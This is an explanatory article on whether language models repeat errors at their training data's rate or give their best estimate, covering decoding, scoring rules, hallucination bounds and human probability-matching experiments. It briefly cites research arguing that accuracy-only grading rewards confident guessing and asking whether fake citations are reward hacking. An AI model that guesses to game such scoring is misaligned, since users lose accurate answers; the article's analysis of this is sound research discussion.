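# Do language models repeat errors at the rate found in their data, or give their best estimate?

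## How a language model turns training text into an answer

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each continuation is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Companies build a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at predicting a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Some of that text is false, and a program that predicts what people write has to give their mistakes some probability too.

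If a model answers questions by drawing at random from the probabilities it has learned, it will give a false answer about as often as its sources do. Psychologists call this probability matching, where an answer with a 70% probability comes up 70% of the time. The alternative is maximizing, or always giving the most probable answer. Someone who is 70% sure of a fact would normally give the same answer every time if asked ten times. Whether a language model also maximizes depends on how training shapes its probabilities and how other software turns those probabilities into text.

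### From text to probabilities

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four tokens. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write a whole sentence, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

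The probabilities come from pretraining. At each position in the training text, the training program takes the probability that the model gave to the token that came next and computes the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.82 if the text above continues with "all", and about 2.53 if it continues with "that", which the model gave a low probability. The program then changes the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the average loss, and repeats this over the whole collection.

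Jurafsky and Martin note that a model can learn a lot this way, including that the square root of 4 is 2 and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. But the penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. A training text that names Sydney as the capital of Australia raises the probability of "Sydney" in the same way that a correct text raises the probability of "Canberra". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining as estimating a probability distribution over text from a collection that "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". Average log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies, so ideal pretraining would produce a model with the same distribution as its data. No real model achieves this, because it would need a prohibitive amount of text.

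A model at this stage is called a base model. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in two steps. Developers first continue training with the same log loss on instructions paired with good responses. Then they show the model pairs of responses to the same request, one of which people preferred, and use reinforcement learning or a related method to make the preferred kind more probable. The ideal result of this second step differs from that of training on log loss. Wagner and Abend (2025) note in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* that a model that only maximized its reward would put all its probability on the single best-rated response. Developers add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained distribution, so an assistant ends up somewhere between that distribution and the reward-maximizing one. Evidence about base models therefore doesn't automatically apply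 to assistants.

### From probabilities to text

Decoding is the procedure that picks the tokens. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so that "your" follows "So long and thanks for" 15% of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". A setting called temperature, written τ, covers the ground between them. The software divides every score *u* by τ before applying softmax:

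p(token i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

At τ = 1 nothing changes and the software samples from the learned distribution. A lower τ stretches the gaps between scores, which moves probability toward the top token, and near 0 the result is almost the same as greedy decoding. A τ above 1 flattens the distribution. Jurafsky and Martin give these values for the four-token example:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
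|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Neither extreme works well for general writing. Greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text. Pure sampling picks odd tokens often enough to produce strange sentences, because there are so many of them, even though each one is improbable.

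People who use the newest models mostly cannot choose the temperature. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI instructs developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model reasons before answering, and on GPT-6 Astra they cannot switch that reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also asks developers to leave the setting out, and some values produce an error. Google ignores the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward and plans to reject requests that include it. The forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* gives a small hint about the temperature used instead, at least for that older family. A developer who requested 0.1 from a GPT-5 model got an error message to the effect that the model supported only the default of 1. If that 1 means the same as in the formula, the model was sampling from its post-training distribution without adjusting it.

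### The 70/30 example

Suppose that 70% of the relevant training texts correctly give Canberra as the capital of Australia and 30% give Sydney. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose also that the model has learned these frequencies exactly and that each answer is a single token.

If a thousand people ask and the software samples at temperature 1, about 700 get Canberra and 300 get Sydney. This is called matching, because the model gives false answers at the base rate of error, which is the share of relevant training texts that give a false answer to the question. Greedy decoding gives all thousand people Canberra, which is called maximizing. Temperatures in between give intermediate results. By the formula, Canberra comes up 84% of the time at 0.5, and Sydney comes up in only about one answer in 5,000 at 0.1.

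If 70% of the texts instead give Sydney, matching still gets 300 answers right, but maximizing gets none. Always picking the most probable answer removes errors only when the correct answer is already the most probable, and it adds errors when a mistake is more probable than the correct answer.

It is also hard to say which training text is "relevant" to a question. A model's probabilities depend on all the text that comes before the answer, so the model may draw on a different mix of sources when a question is laid out like a geography quiz than when the same question comes up in the middle of a careless chat. Most real questions have no single base rate of error that anyone could look up. Experiments are much easier to interpret when the researchers wrote the training data themselves and know exactly how much of it is false.

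### Written often, probable as text, probably true

Three quantities are easy to confuse: how often people write a claim, the probability a model assigns to it as the next text, and the probability that it is true. In the example, the first two are both assumed to be 70%. The probability that Canberra is the capital is practically 100% for anyone who has checked an atlas.

People leave out what they take to be obvious, so frequency in text can be a poor guide to the world. Wagner and Abend mention a finding by Paik and colleagues that models lean toward describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a language model captures what people are likely to write on the websites that are easy to collect.

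The share of texts that make a claim can also be lower than the probability that the claim is true. Suppose ten writers independently look up Australia's capital, each with a 70% chance of getting it right, and seven write Canberra while three write Sydney. If the two cities seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds in favor of Canberra are now (0.7/0.3)⁷⁻³, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. With more writers, this probability approaches 100%, although the share of texts that say Canberra stays at 70%. Wagner and Abend cite this effect, the wisdom of the crowd, and add that it holds in some domains and fails in others. It fails, for instance, if most of the seven copied from one another.

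A model's best estimate is the answer most probably true given all the information it has. The probability that this answer is true can differ from the probability of the corresponding text, and the answer may not be the most common one. For example, seventy percent of texts might repeat a myth while a minority of better sources explain how the myth arose.

Wagner and Abend work out what follows from this with a biased coin, one that lands heads more than half the time. Say the chance of heads is 60%. There are three defensible probabilities for a model to put on the word "heads", depending on the job:

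- If the job is to continue a written report of a toss, the right figure is the frequency of "heads" in such reports. This may well be above 60%, since models are biased toward heads even when the prompt describes the coin as fair, which Wagner and Abend put down to the training data. They call this distribution estimation.
- If the job is to give the chance of the event itself, the right figure is 60%. They call this target distribution estimation, because the thing to estimate differs from the thing that produced the data.
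- If the job is to predict a toss that nobody has seen, and only being right counts, the right figure is 100%. Any "tails" lowers the expected score. They call this response prediction.

The same distinction applies to grammar. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a probability roughly equal to its frequency in text. If someone instead asks the model which word is most likely to come next, it should answer "are" almost every time. Wagner and Abend use a survey of American adults to imagine a model that answers the question "Is Earth flat or round?" in the same proportions as the public (80% round, 10% flat, 10% unsure). This model would represent the population accurately, but it would also argue for a flat Earth in about one conversation in ten, possibly with complete confidence.

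On this view, it is a mistake to read the probability that a model generates an answer as its confidence in that answer. A model that is 70% confident in Canberra and aims to be accurate should always answer Canberra. Wagner and Abend criticize much earlier work on these grounds, including a 2024 paper in which Kalai and Vempala derive a minimum rate of false statements for models whose probabilities match outcomes. The objection seems right about what an accurate assistant should do. It is weaker against a claim about what a base model will do, because pretraining does not optimize for accuracy in that sense. Wagner and Abend's argument is also about ideal models, their paper reports no new experiments, and they describe the three-way division as coarse.

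They warn that a model that gives the same answer every time in an experiment may look like a maximizer only because its training texts agree. Suppose the training texts that follow a question all come from people who had the same information and each gave their single best guess. Those texts contain only that guess, so a model that matches them perfectly will give only that guess too.

### Strings and answers

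Real answers are rarely one token long, and there are many ways to word each of them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", three strings that express one answer. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. Decoding software picks tokens and never computes that sum, which can matter a great deal. Here is the 70/30 example again, with the true answer spread over three wordings:

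| String | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 30% | false |
| Canberra | 25% | true |
| The capital is Canberra | 25% | true |
| The answer is Canberra | 20% | true |

Although Canberra is the most probable answer, at 70%, the most probable string is "Sydney". A procedure that always chose the most probable string, called the mode of the distribution over strings, would give the false answer every time.

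Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Columbia University's lecture notes *Generation* explain that this is an approximation that takes little compute, whereas finding the most probable whole string means searching a space that grows exponentially with length. In the table, two of the strings begin with "The", so it has a 45% probability as the first token. Greedy decoding starts there and ends up at Canberra. If one of those two strings were "It's Canberra" instead, no first token would be more probable than "Sydney" at 30%. Greedy decoding would then give everyone the false answer, even though the true answer would still have 70% of the probability.

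Holtzman and colleagues named this effect surface form competition and showed it in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Given the options "USA" and "Canada" for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" the higher probability. When "USA" is replaced with the rare form "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) sets out a limit for multiple-choice questions. The effect cannot change the chosen option if the total probability of all strings outside the list is less than the gap between the top two options. In the table above, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are 5 points apart and other strings have 45 points, so the effect could change which of the two is chosen.

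To measure how often a model gives an answer, researchers have to group strings by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many responses to each question at temperature 1, use a second language model to reduce each response to a short answer, and count how often each short answer appears.

### Two questions about false answers

If the share of false texts in a model's training data rises from 10% to 30%, does its share of false answers also rise from 10% to 30%? *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests a version of this question by training models from scratch on texts that solve the same mathematical problem both correctly and incorrectly. It compares the correct solution with every wrong one that the error-generating program could have produced, because a comparison with only one would be misleading. When errors can take many forms, each form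 is rare, so a model that only reproduces frequencies will assign the correct solution a higher probability than any single wrong one. When all the wrong solutions are included, such a model scores exactly 0.5.

The other question is whether the model contains a better estimate than its answers reflect. In the plain 70/30 case it does, in a modest sense, because the learned probabilities favor Canberra even though sampling sometimes produces Sydney. In the reversed case the probabilities favor Sydney, so a better estimate would have to appear elsewhere, such as in the model's answers to related questions or in its internal activity.

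A language model can also give a false answer when it has no false text to copy and no better answer to give. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will make errors even when its training data contain none. Their example is birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The best the model could do in these cases is decline to answer.

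## What scoring rules and decision theory say about matching and maximizing

Pretraining scores the probabilities a model assigns to text, but someone asking a question usually cares whether the answer they get is right. Sampling from a model's probabilities can reduce accuracy even when they are the best possible for predicting text.

### Why log loss rewards matching the text

Suppose that "Canberra" comes next in 70% of texts and "Sydney" in 30%. A model gives "Canberra" the probability q and "Sydney" the rest. Its expected log loss is

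−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. At q = 0.7 this is about 0.61. A model that sets q to 0.99 does slightly better whenever the text says "Canberra", but it pays 4.6 nats whenever the text says "Sydney", so its average is about 1.39. A model that ruled out "Sydney" completely would have an infinite expected loss.

The same thing happens at any frequency p. The slope of the expected loss is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is negative when q is below p, zero at q = p and positive above it. For any number of possible continuations,

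−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The term −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the text, and no model can reduce it. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the model's distribution equals the real one and positive otherwise. It accounts for the extra 0.78 nats of loss at q = 0.99.

Statisticians have a general name for scores with this property. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, imagine a forecaster who reports a distribution P and receives a reward S(P, x) when the outcome x occurs. Write S(P, Q) for the average reward when outcomes really follow the distribution Q. The scoring rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so that nobody can gain by reporting something other than their true belief. It is strictly proper if any other report does worse. (As *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025)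 points out, most recent work reverses the sign and looks for the lowest score, which is also how log loss works.)

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is strictly proper too. For a yes-or-no outcome it is the squared difference between the reported probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Its expected value is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is again lowest at q = p. Here are both penalties when the real frequency is 70%:

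| Reported probability | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 |

Log loss penalizes overconfidence much more severely, but the best report is the same. A base model trained with another strictly proper rule would still learn how often people write "Sydney".

### One answer, marked right or wrong

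An examiner who gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one doesn't see the probabilities behind the answer. Gneiting and Raftery call the corresponding rule for forecasts the zero-one score. The forecaster earns a point if the mode of the forecast, its most probable outcome, occurs. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because the score depends only on which outcome the forecast makes most probable. If Canberra has a 70% chance of being right, forecasts of 51%, 70% and 99% for Canberra all earn 0.7 points on average.

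Suppose that the forecaster draws an answer at random, choosing Canberra with probability q. The expected mark is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This increases with q, so the best choice is q = 1. In general, the expected mark for a randomly drawn answer is the average probability that the forecaster gave to the correct one. Gneiting and Raftery show that a rule of this form, the linear score, isn't proper, because forecasters can raise their expected score by exaggerating the probability of whatever they think most likely.

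This kind of marking also discourages "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that when every mark is either 0 or 1 and abstaining always gets 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that both next-word prediction and accuracy-based evaluation reward unwarranted guesses. If wrong answers are penalized, abstaining can be the best response when the model is unsure.

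How much accuracy matching loses depends on what the 70% means. Take a set of questions where a model assigns 70% probability to one answer and 30% to another, and let *a* be the share of questions on which the 70% answer is true. Maximizing has an accuracy of *a*, and matching has an accuracy of 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*).

| Share of questions on which the 70% answer is true | Matching is right | Maximizing is right |
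|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 30% | 0% |

If the model is calibrated, the 70% answer is true on 70% of the questions. Under matching, the model gives that answer and is right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the questions, and gives the other answer and is right on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, for a total accuracy of 58%. Under maximizing, it always gives the 70% answer, so its accuracy is 70%.

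The Canberra example belongs in the first row, because it is a single question that most texts answer correctly. A model in that row is underconfident about the facts, even if its probabilities match the frequencies in the text exactly. The break-even point is 50%, so maximizing is the better policy for any set of questions on which the favored answer is usually true.

When the model's probabilities equal the shares in its training text, matching gives false answers as often as the text does, in every row. In the calibrated row that rate averages 42%, because the false answer appears in 30% of the texts on most questions and 70% on the rest.

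When there are two possible answers and the probabilities are calibrated, matching is less accurate than maximizing by (1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the favored answer. The gap is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when p is 75%. It can be twice as large when there are many possible answers. If the favored answer has a 50% chance of being true and the remaining probability is spread thinly over hundreds of alternatives, maximizing is right half the time and matching barely more than a quarter of the time. Language models are often in this position, because there are many ways to get a name or a date wrong.

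Errors also accumulate in longer texts. Suppose a short biography contains ten independent claims, each a choice between two options, and the model gives one option in each a calibrated probability of 90%. The chance that all ten claims are right is about 35% if the model maximizes and 14% if it matches.

### The price of copying a neighbor

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out a classical version of this loss in 1967 for the nearest-neighbor rule, a simple method of sorting things into two classes. The rule finds the labeled example most similar to the new case and copies its label. With enough examples, the neighbor is almost identical to the new case, so its label is effectively another draw from the same probabilities.

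If cases of this kind belong to class 1 with probability η, the nearest neighbor's label differs from the true one with probability 2η(1 − η). This is also the error rate of matching, and it equals 42% when η is 0.7. The best possible rule always picks the more likely class, and at the same η it errs 30% of the time. Averaged over all cases, the nearest-neighbor error tends toward 2E[η(1 − η)], where E denotes the average. Cover and Hart showed, under some conditions on the data, that this is at most 2R\*(1 − R\*), where R\* is the lowest error rate that any rule could reach. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two proofs that hold for every distribution.

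So copying a neighbor at most doubles the error. If the best rule errs on 1% of cases, copying errs on just under 2% at worst. The same limit applies to matching when there are more than two answers. If the most likely answer has probability m, matching is right at least m² of the time, so its error is at most 1 − m², which is less than twice the best rule's error of 1 − m.

A language model that samples at temperature 1 behaves somewhat like a person who picks one relevant document at random and copies its answer. The guarantee that matching errs at most twice as often as maximizing depends on the probabilities being correct about the truth. If 70% of texts give the right answer to every question, matching errs 30% of the time and maximizing never errs, so the guarantee fails.

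### When it makes sense to choose at random

Choosing at random can be worthwhile if the chooser learns from the results. For example, a doctor might have two treatments and limited evidence that makes it 70% probable that treatment A is better. Under Thompson sampling, which William Thompson described in 1933, the doctor draws a possible pair of cure rates at random from current beliefs for each new patient and gives the treatment that is better in that draw. About 70% of patients will then get A, which is probability matching. The patients who get B can expect a slightly worse result, but their results help the doctor treat later patients. As the evidence builds up, nearly all patients get the better treatment.

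Random answers are useful in reinforcement learning, which requires sampling different responses to determine which earn more reward. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia usually gets no such benefit, because the model's weights stay the same after the conversation and most users never report a wrong answer.

Competition is another reason to randomize. A soccer player who always shoots penalties to the left is easy for the goalkeeper to predict. In the game of matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, the only safe strategy is to choose heads at random half the time. These proportions depend on the game's payoffs, not on how probable some fact is, and a person looking up a capital city isn't trying to exploit a predictable answer. Sampling makes more sense when someone asks for a poem or a name for a cat,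 because many answers are good and people may want variety.

### False statements from true text

The false answers in these examples all come from false text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) ask how often a model would hallucinate, or generate plausible falsehoods, if every training text were true. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. An example is that a certain person had a tuna sandwich at a certain place last Tuesday. The theorem doesn't cover systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, since a model can learn the rule behind those.

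The argument starts with an estimate of how many facts are missing from the training data. It assumes that each document states one fact and that the documents are independent draws from the same source. If we remove one document at random, its fact will be missing from the rest only if no other document states it. The share of documents whose fact appears exactly once therefore estimates the chance that the next document will state a new fact. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

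If the share is 20%, a model that predicts future documents well should reserve about 20% of its probability for statements it has never seen. But it can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. For example, somebody's lunch last Tuesday was one meal out of thousands of possibilities. Nearly all of the reserved probability therefore goes to false statements, and about 20% of the statements sampled from the model are false.

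For at least 99% of training sets, Kalai and Vempala show that

rate of false statements ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents the last term is less than one percentage point, and the term before it is tiny for facts like lunches. Miscalibration has a special meaning here. Group the statements by the probability the model gives them, and compare that probability with their average real frequency in each group. The model is calibrated if the two agree in every group.

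If half of all posts about lunches contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should make up facts in about half of the lunch posts it writes. The titles of books and articles usually appear in several places, so calibration doesn't require a model to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suspect that models invent titles for other reasons, such as limited capacity. They also show that, for well-calibrated models, nobody could prove a minimum rate of made-up facts much higher than the share of facts that appear only once in the data.

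### Telling valid statements from invalid ones

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in September 2025 to cover prompts, answers of "I don't know" and kinds of error other than missing facts. Their main idea is that a model that can generate only valid text must, in a sense, be able to recognize it. In its simplest form, their inequality is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- *err* is the probability that a text sampled from the model is an error.
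- *err_iiv* is the model's error rate on an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model counts as accepting a text if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible texts that are valid and erroneous.
- δ measures miscalibration at that threshold. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all accepted texts and the share of training text that they make up.

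The proof treats wrongly accepted errors and wrongly rejected valid texts separately. Each error that the model wrongly accepts has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that weight. Valid texts that the model wrongly rejects lead to errors less directly. Suppose rejected texts make up 30% of the training distribution. Then the model must give 30% of its probability, give or take δ, to texts below the threshold. Valid texts can account for very little of this, at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| in total, so the rest goes to errors.

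δ should be small after pretraining. Suppose the accepted texts make up 70% of the training data, but the model gives them only 60% of its probability. Scaling all of their probabilities up a little would reduce the log loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the loss's slope under this rescaling, and that slope is zero at a minimum. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment and that training gets close to a minimum. It needs calibration at only one threshold, which is a much weaker condition than calibration everywhere.

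A model can fail the imaginary test for reasons other than missing facts. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from the two before it. It must therefore assign the same probabilities to "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". If both prompts are equally common and these are the only two options, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much correct text it has seen. Kalai and colleagues put letter counting in the same category, though more computation at the time of answering can fix that kind of error. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found the one D.

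### Birthdays

No amount of computation can recover the birthday of a person who never appears in the training data. If we ignore leap years and seasonal patterns, the model's best distribution gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Sampling a date from this distribution (matching) and always giving the same date for that person (maximizing) each have a 1/365 chance of being right, so both have an error rate of 99.7%.

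The inequality of Kalai and colleagues gives almost exactly this figure. With one valid date and 364 wrong ones, the threshold is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the test, and err_iiv is 1/2. No text has a probability above the threshold, so δ is zero. The minimum error is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%.

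If the model instead always names one date, it is badly miscalibrated, with δ close to 1, and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops to practically zero. But its actual error rate hasn't changed, so miscalibration can remove the mathematical guarantee of errors without reducing the errors themselves.

Real collections mix famous birthdays with obscure ones. Albert Einstein's appears in many documents, while another person's may appear only in an obituary. For such a mixture, Kalai and colleagues prove, again for 99% of training sets, that

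err ≥ (share of facts seen once) − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. With 20% of birthdays seen once, a hundred million examples and a δ of zero, the minimum works out at about 18%. With a million examples it falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand the formula guarantees nothing. The rule of thumb that a 20% share means at least 20% errors is thus a large-sample approximation. It is a good one, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorizes every birthday it has seen, guesses at random on the others and errs about 20% of the time.

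"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the fall. Three attempts prove little, but varied answers are what one would expect from sampling when the model gives no date a much higher probability than the others.

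### How well the assumptions hold

These theorems rest on several simplifications. They treat documents as independent and limit each to one fact, which is plainly unrealistic, although Kalai and Vempala say the one-fact limit mainly saves notation. The assumption of error-free text matters more here. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the Kalai–Vempala framework has no independent notion of truth, because a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. If a model trained on Wikipedia repeats a mistake from Wikipedia, the mistake counts as a fact under the theorem. Kalai and colleagues mention copied errors under the heading "garbage in, garbage out" but do not treat them formally. The minimum rates therefore apply to a different failure from repeating false text, and a model can have both.

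Das and Srivastava show that, within the same framework, a model that gives up calibration can avoid errors only if it stops saying new things. They call the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data its innovation rate. A model that spreads this probability widely puts most of it on falsehoods, because few unseen statements are true. Concentrating it on a few statements doesn't help, because the model has no basis for picking the true ones. If at most one unseen statement in a million could be true, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the new statements the model produces are false. More training data can't eliminate errors as long as the innovation rate stays above zero.

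Their experiment is less convincing than the proof. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and four language models whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs that failed this test closely followed the share that were new. But the test measured whether an output sounded like a review, not whether it was true, and Das and Srivastava leave open whether the pattern holds for modern language models.

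Miao and Kearns (2025) test the original bound more directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 sampled movie records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, false records rose from about 0% to 50%. False records rose only half as much as the share, but this is compatible with a lower bound that subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also grew.

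They then deliberately miscalibrated two sizes each of two older models, Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2, by training them further on invented biographies and repeating some of the examples several times. In a T5 model, this reduced false statements in free writing by roughly 40% when 28% of the facts appeared once and the repetition came at the end of training. The GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, improved by only 8–10% when the repetition came at the start, and got worse when it came at the end.

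Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes a model concentrate on facts it has learned well. Maximizing has a similar effect in free writing, where the model can choose its subject. Neither repetition nor maximizing can give a model the birthday of a person who never appears in the data. On prompted questions about the biographies, the T5 model's accuracy stayed about the same after the change, while the unmodified model kept slowly improving.

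Other theoretical work also finds that reducing errors limits what a model can say. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites a proof by Kalavasis and colleagues that pushing the error rate below a critical level drastically reduces the variety of a model's output. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) concludes from the theory of what computers can and cannot decide that a system that avoids false answers by abstaining may have to abstain on a great many questions. Neither result shows how severe the trade-off is for a particular model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues blame errors on both a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing, without separating the two experimentally. Their work therefore does not show which cause matters more in practice.

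The weakest assumption is probably that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned chemistry can rate some untested compounds as more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that under the original assumption a model could almost never state a new truth, however it learned. The paper replaces this assumption with a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability of being true between α and β. Among the frontier statements that a model generates, the expected ratio of truths to falsehoods then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β).

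They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects, then checking the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. In both fields, models made more correct discoveries when their training data had more facts that appeared only once, although such facts also make models invent details such as what someone ate for lunch.

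This also makes it useful again to choose the most probable answer. If the limits are 30% and 70%, a model that generates only the least plausible frontier statements will produce, on average, three true statements for every seven false ones, while one that generates only the most plausible will produce seven for every three. This improvement depends on distinguishing more plausible statements from less plausible ones, and there is no basis for doing that with birthdays.

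## Experiments on probability matching in people and animals

Psychologists have studied probability matching since the early 1950s, in people and in animals from cockroaches to monkeys. Many people match even when they have been told the exact probabilities, so knowing how probable an answer is doesn't determine how often a person gives it.

### The standard task

In the usual experiment, a person repeatedly predicts whether a green or a red light will come on. Green comes on 70% of the time and red 30%, in random order, and these proportions stay the same throughout. Someone who always predicts green is right 70% of the time, compared with 58% for someone whose predictions match these proportions.

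Grant, Hake and Hornseth ran one of the first probability matching experiments in 1951, and Goodnow published another in 1955. *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) recounts that people tended to predict each light about as often as it came on. This result interested economists too, because anyone who predicts the red light, which comes on 30% of the time, gives up a 70% chance of a reward for a 30% chance of the same reward, which violates a basic principle of rational choice theory.

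*An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching* (Vulkan, 2000) surveyed experiments on repeated choices between two options and noted that researchers disagreed about what "probability matching" meant and whether the data were valid. Many studies report only group averages, which makes it hard to tell what individuals did. If green appears 70% of the time and a group predicts it 85% of the time, everyone may be predicting it at that rate, or half may be matching (70%) while the other half maximize (100%). Psychologists call a rate between matching and maximizing "over-matching".

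Money, feedback and practice bring people closer to maximizing, but slowly. In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy paid people for correct predictions and, after every 50 trials, told them how well they had done and how well an optimal strategy would have done. They counted someone as a maximizer if they predicted the more probable outcome at least 50 times in a row. In the first experiment, 6 of 16 people did this within 300 trials. In the second, only 8 of 12 did, even with 1,800 trials.

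### People and baboons on the same task

Studies of people and animals are hard to compare because animals usually get food and thousands of trials, while people often get neither. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) therefore gave human adults and Guinea baboons closely matched tasks in four preregistered experiments.

In Saldana and colleagues' first experiment, 80 American adults chose between shapes on a screen 240 times and earned 2 cents for each correct choice. Some groups saw two shapes and others saw three. In half of the groups, one shape was correct 70% of the time, and the other one or two shared the remaining 30%. In the other half, every shape was equally likely to be correct, so no strategy could beat any other. The researchers then repeated the 70% conditions with 78 new people and 480 trials.

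People counted as maximizers if they chose the best shape in at least 94% of their last 60 choices, and as matchers if they chose it in between about 57% and 81%. With two shapes, the range for matching overlaps with the range for choosing at random, so the table combines those two groups.

| Task | Maximized | Over-matched | Matched or chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shapes, 240 trials | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
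| Three shapes, 240 trials | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Two shapes, 480 trials | 13 of 39 | 8 of 39 | 18 of 39 |
| Three shapes, 480 trials | 26 of 39 | 6 of 39 | 7 of 39 |

Adding a third shape roughly doubled the share of maximizers, while doubling the length of the experiment made little difference. One possible reason for the increase was that people who chose wrongly among three shapes couldn't tell which of the other two was correct. In the second experiment, people who chose wrongly saw the correct shape, had to select it, and then got the reward anyway. Every strategy therefore earned the same amount. The results were much the same, so neither the missing information nor the money explains why people maximize more with three shapes.

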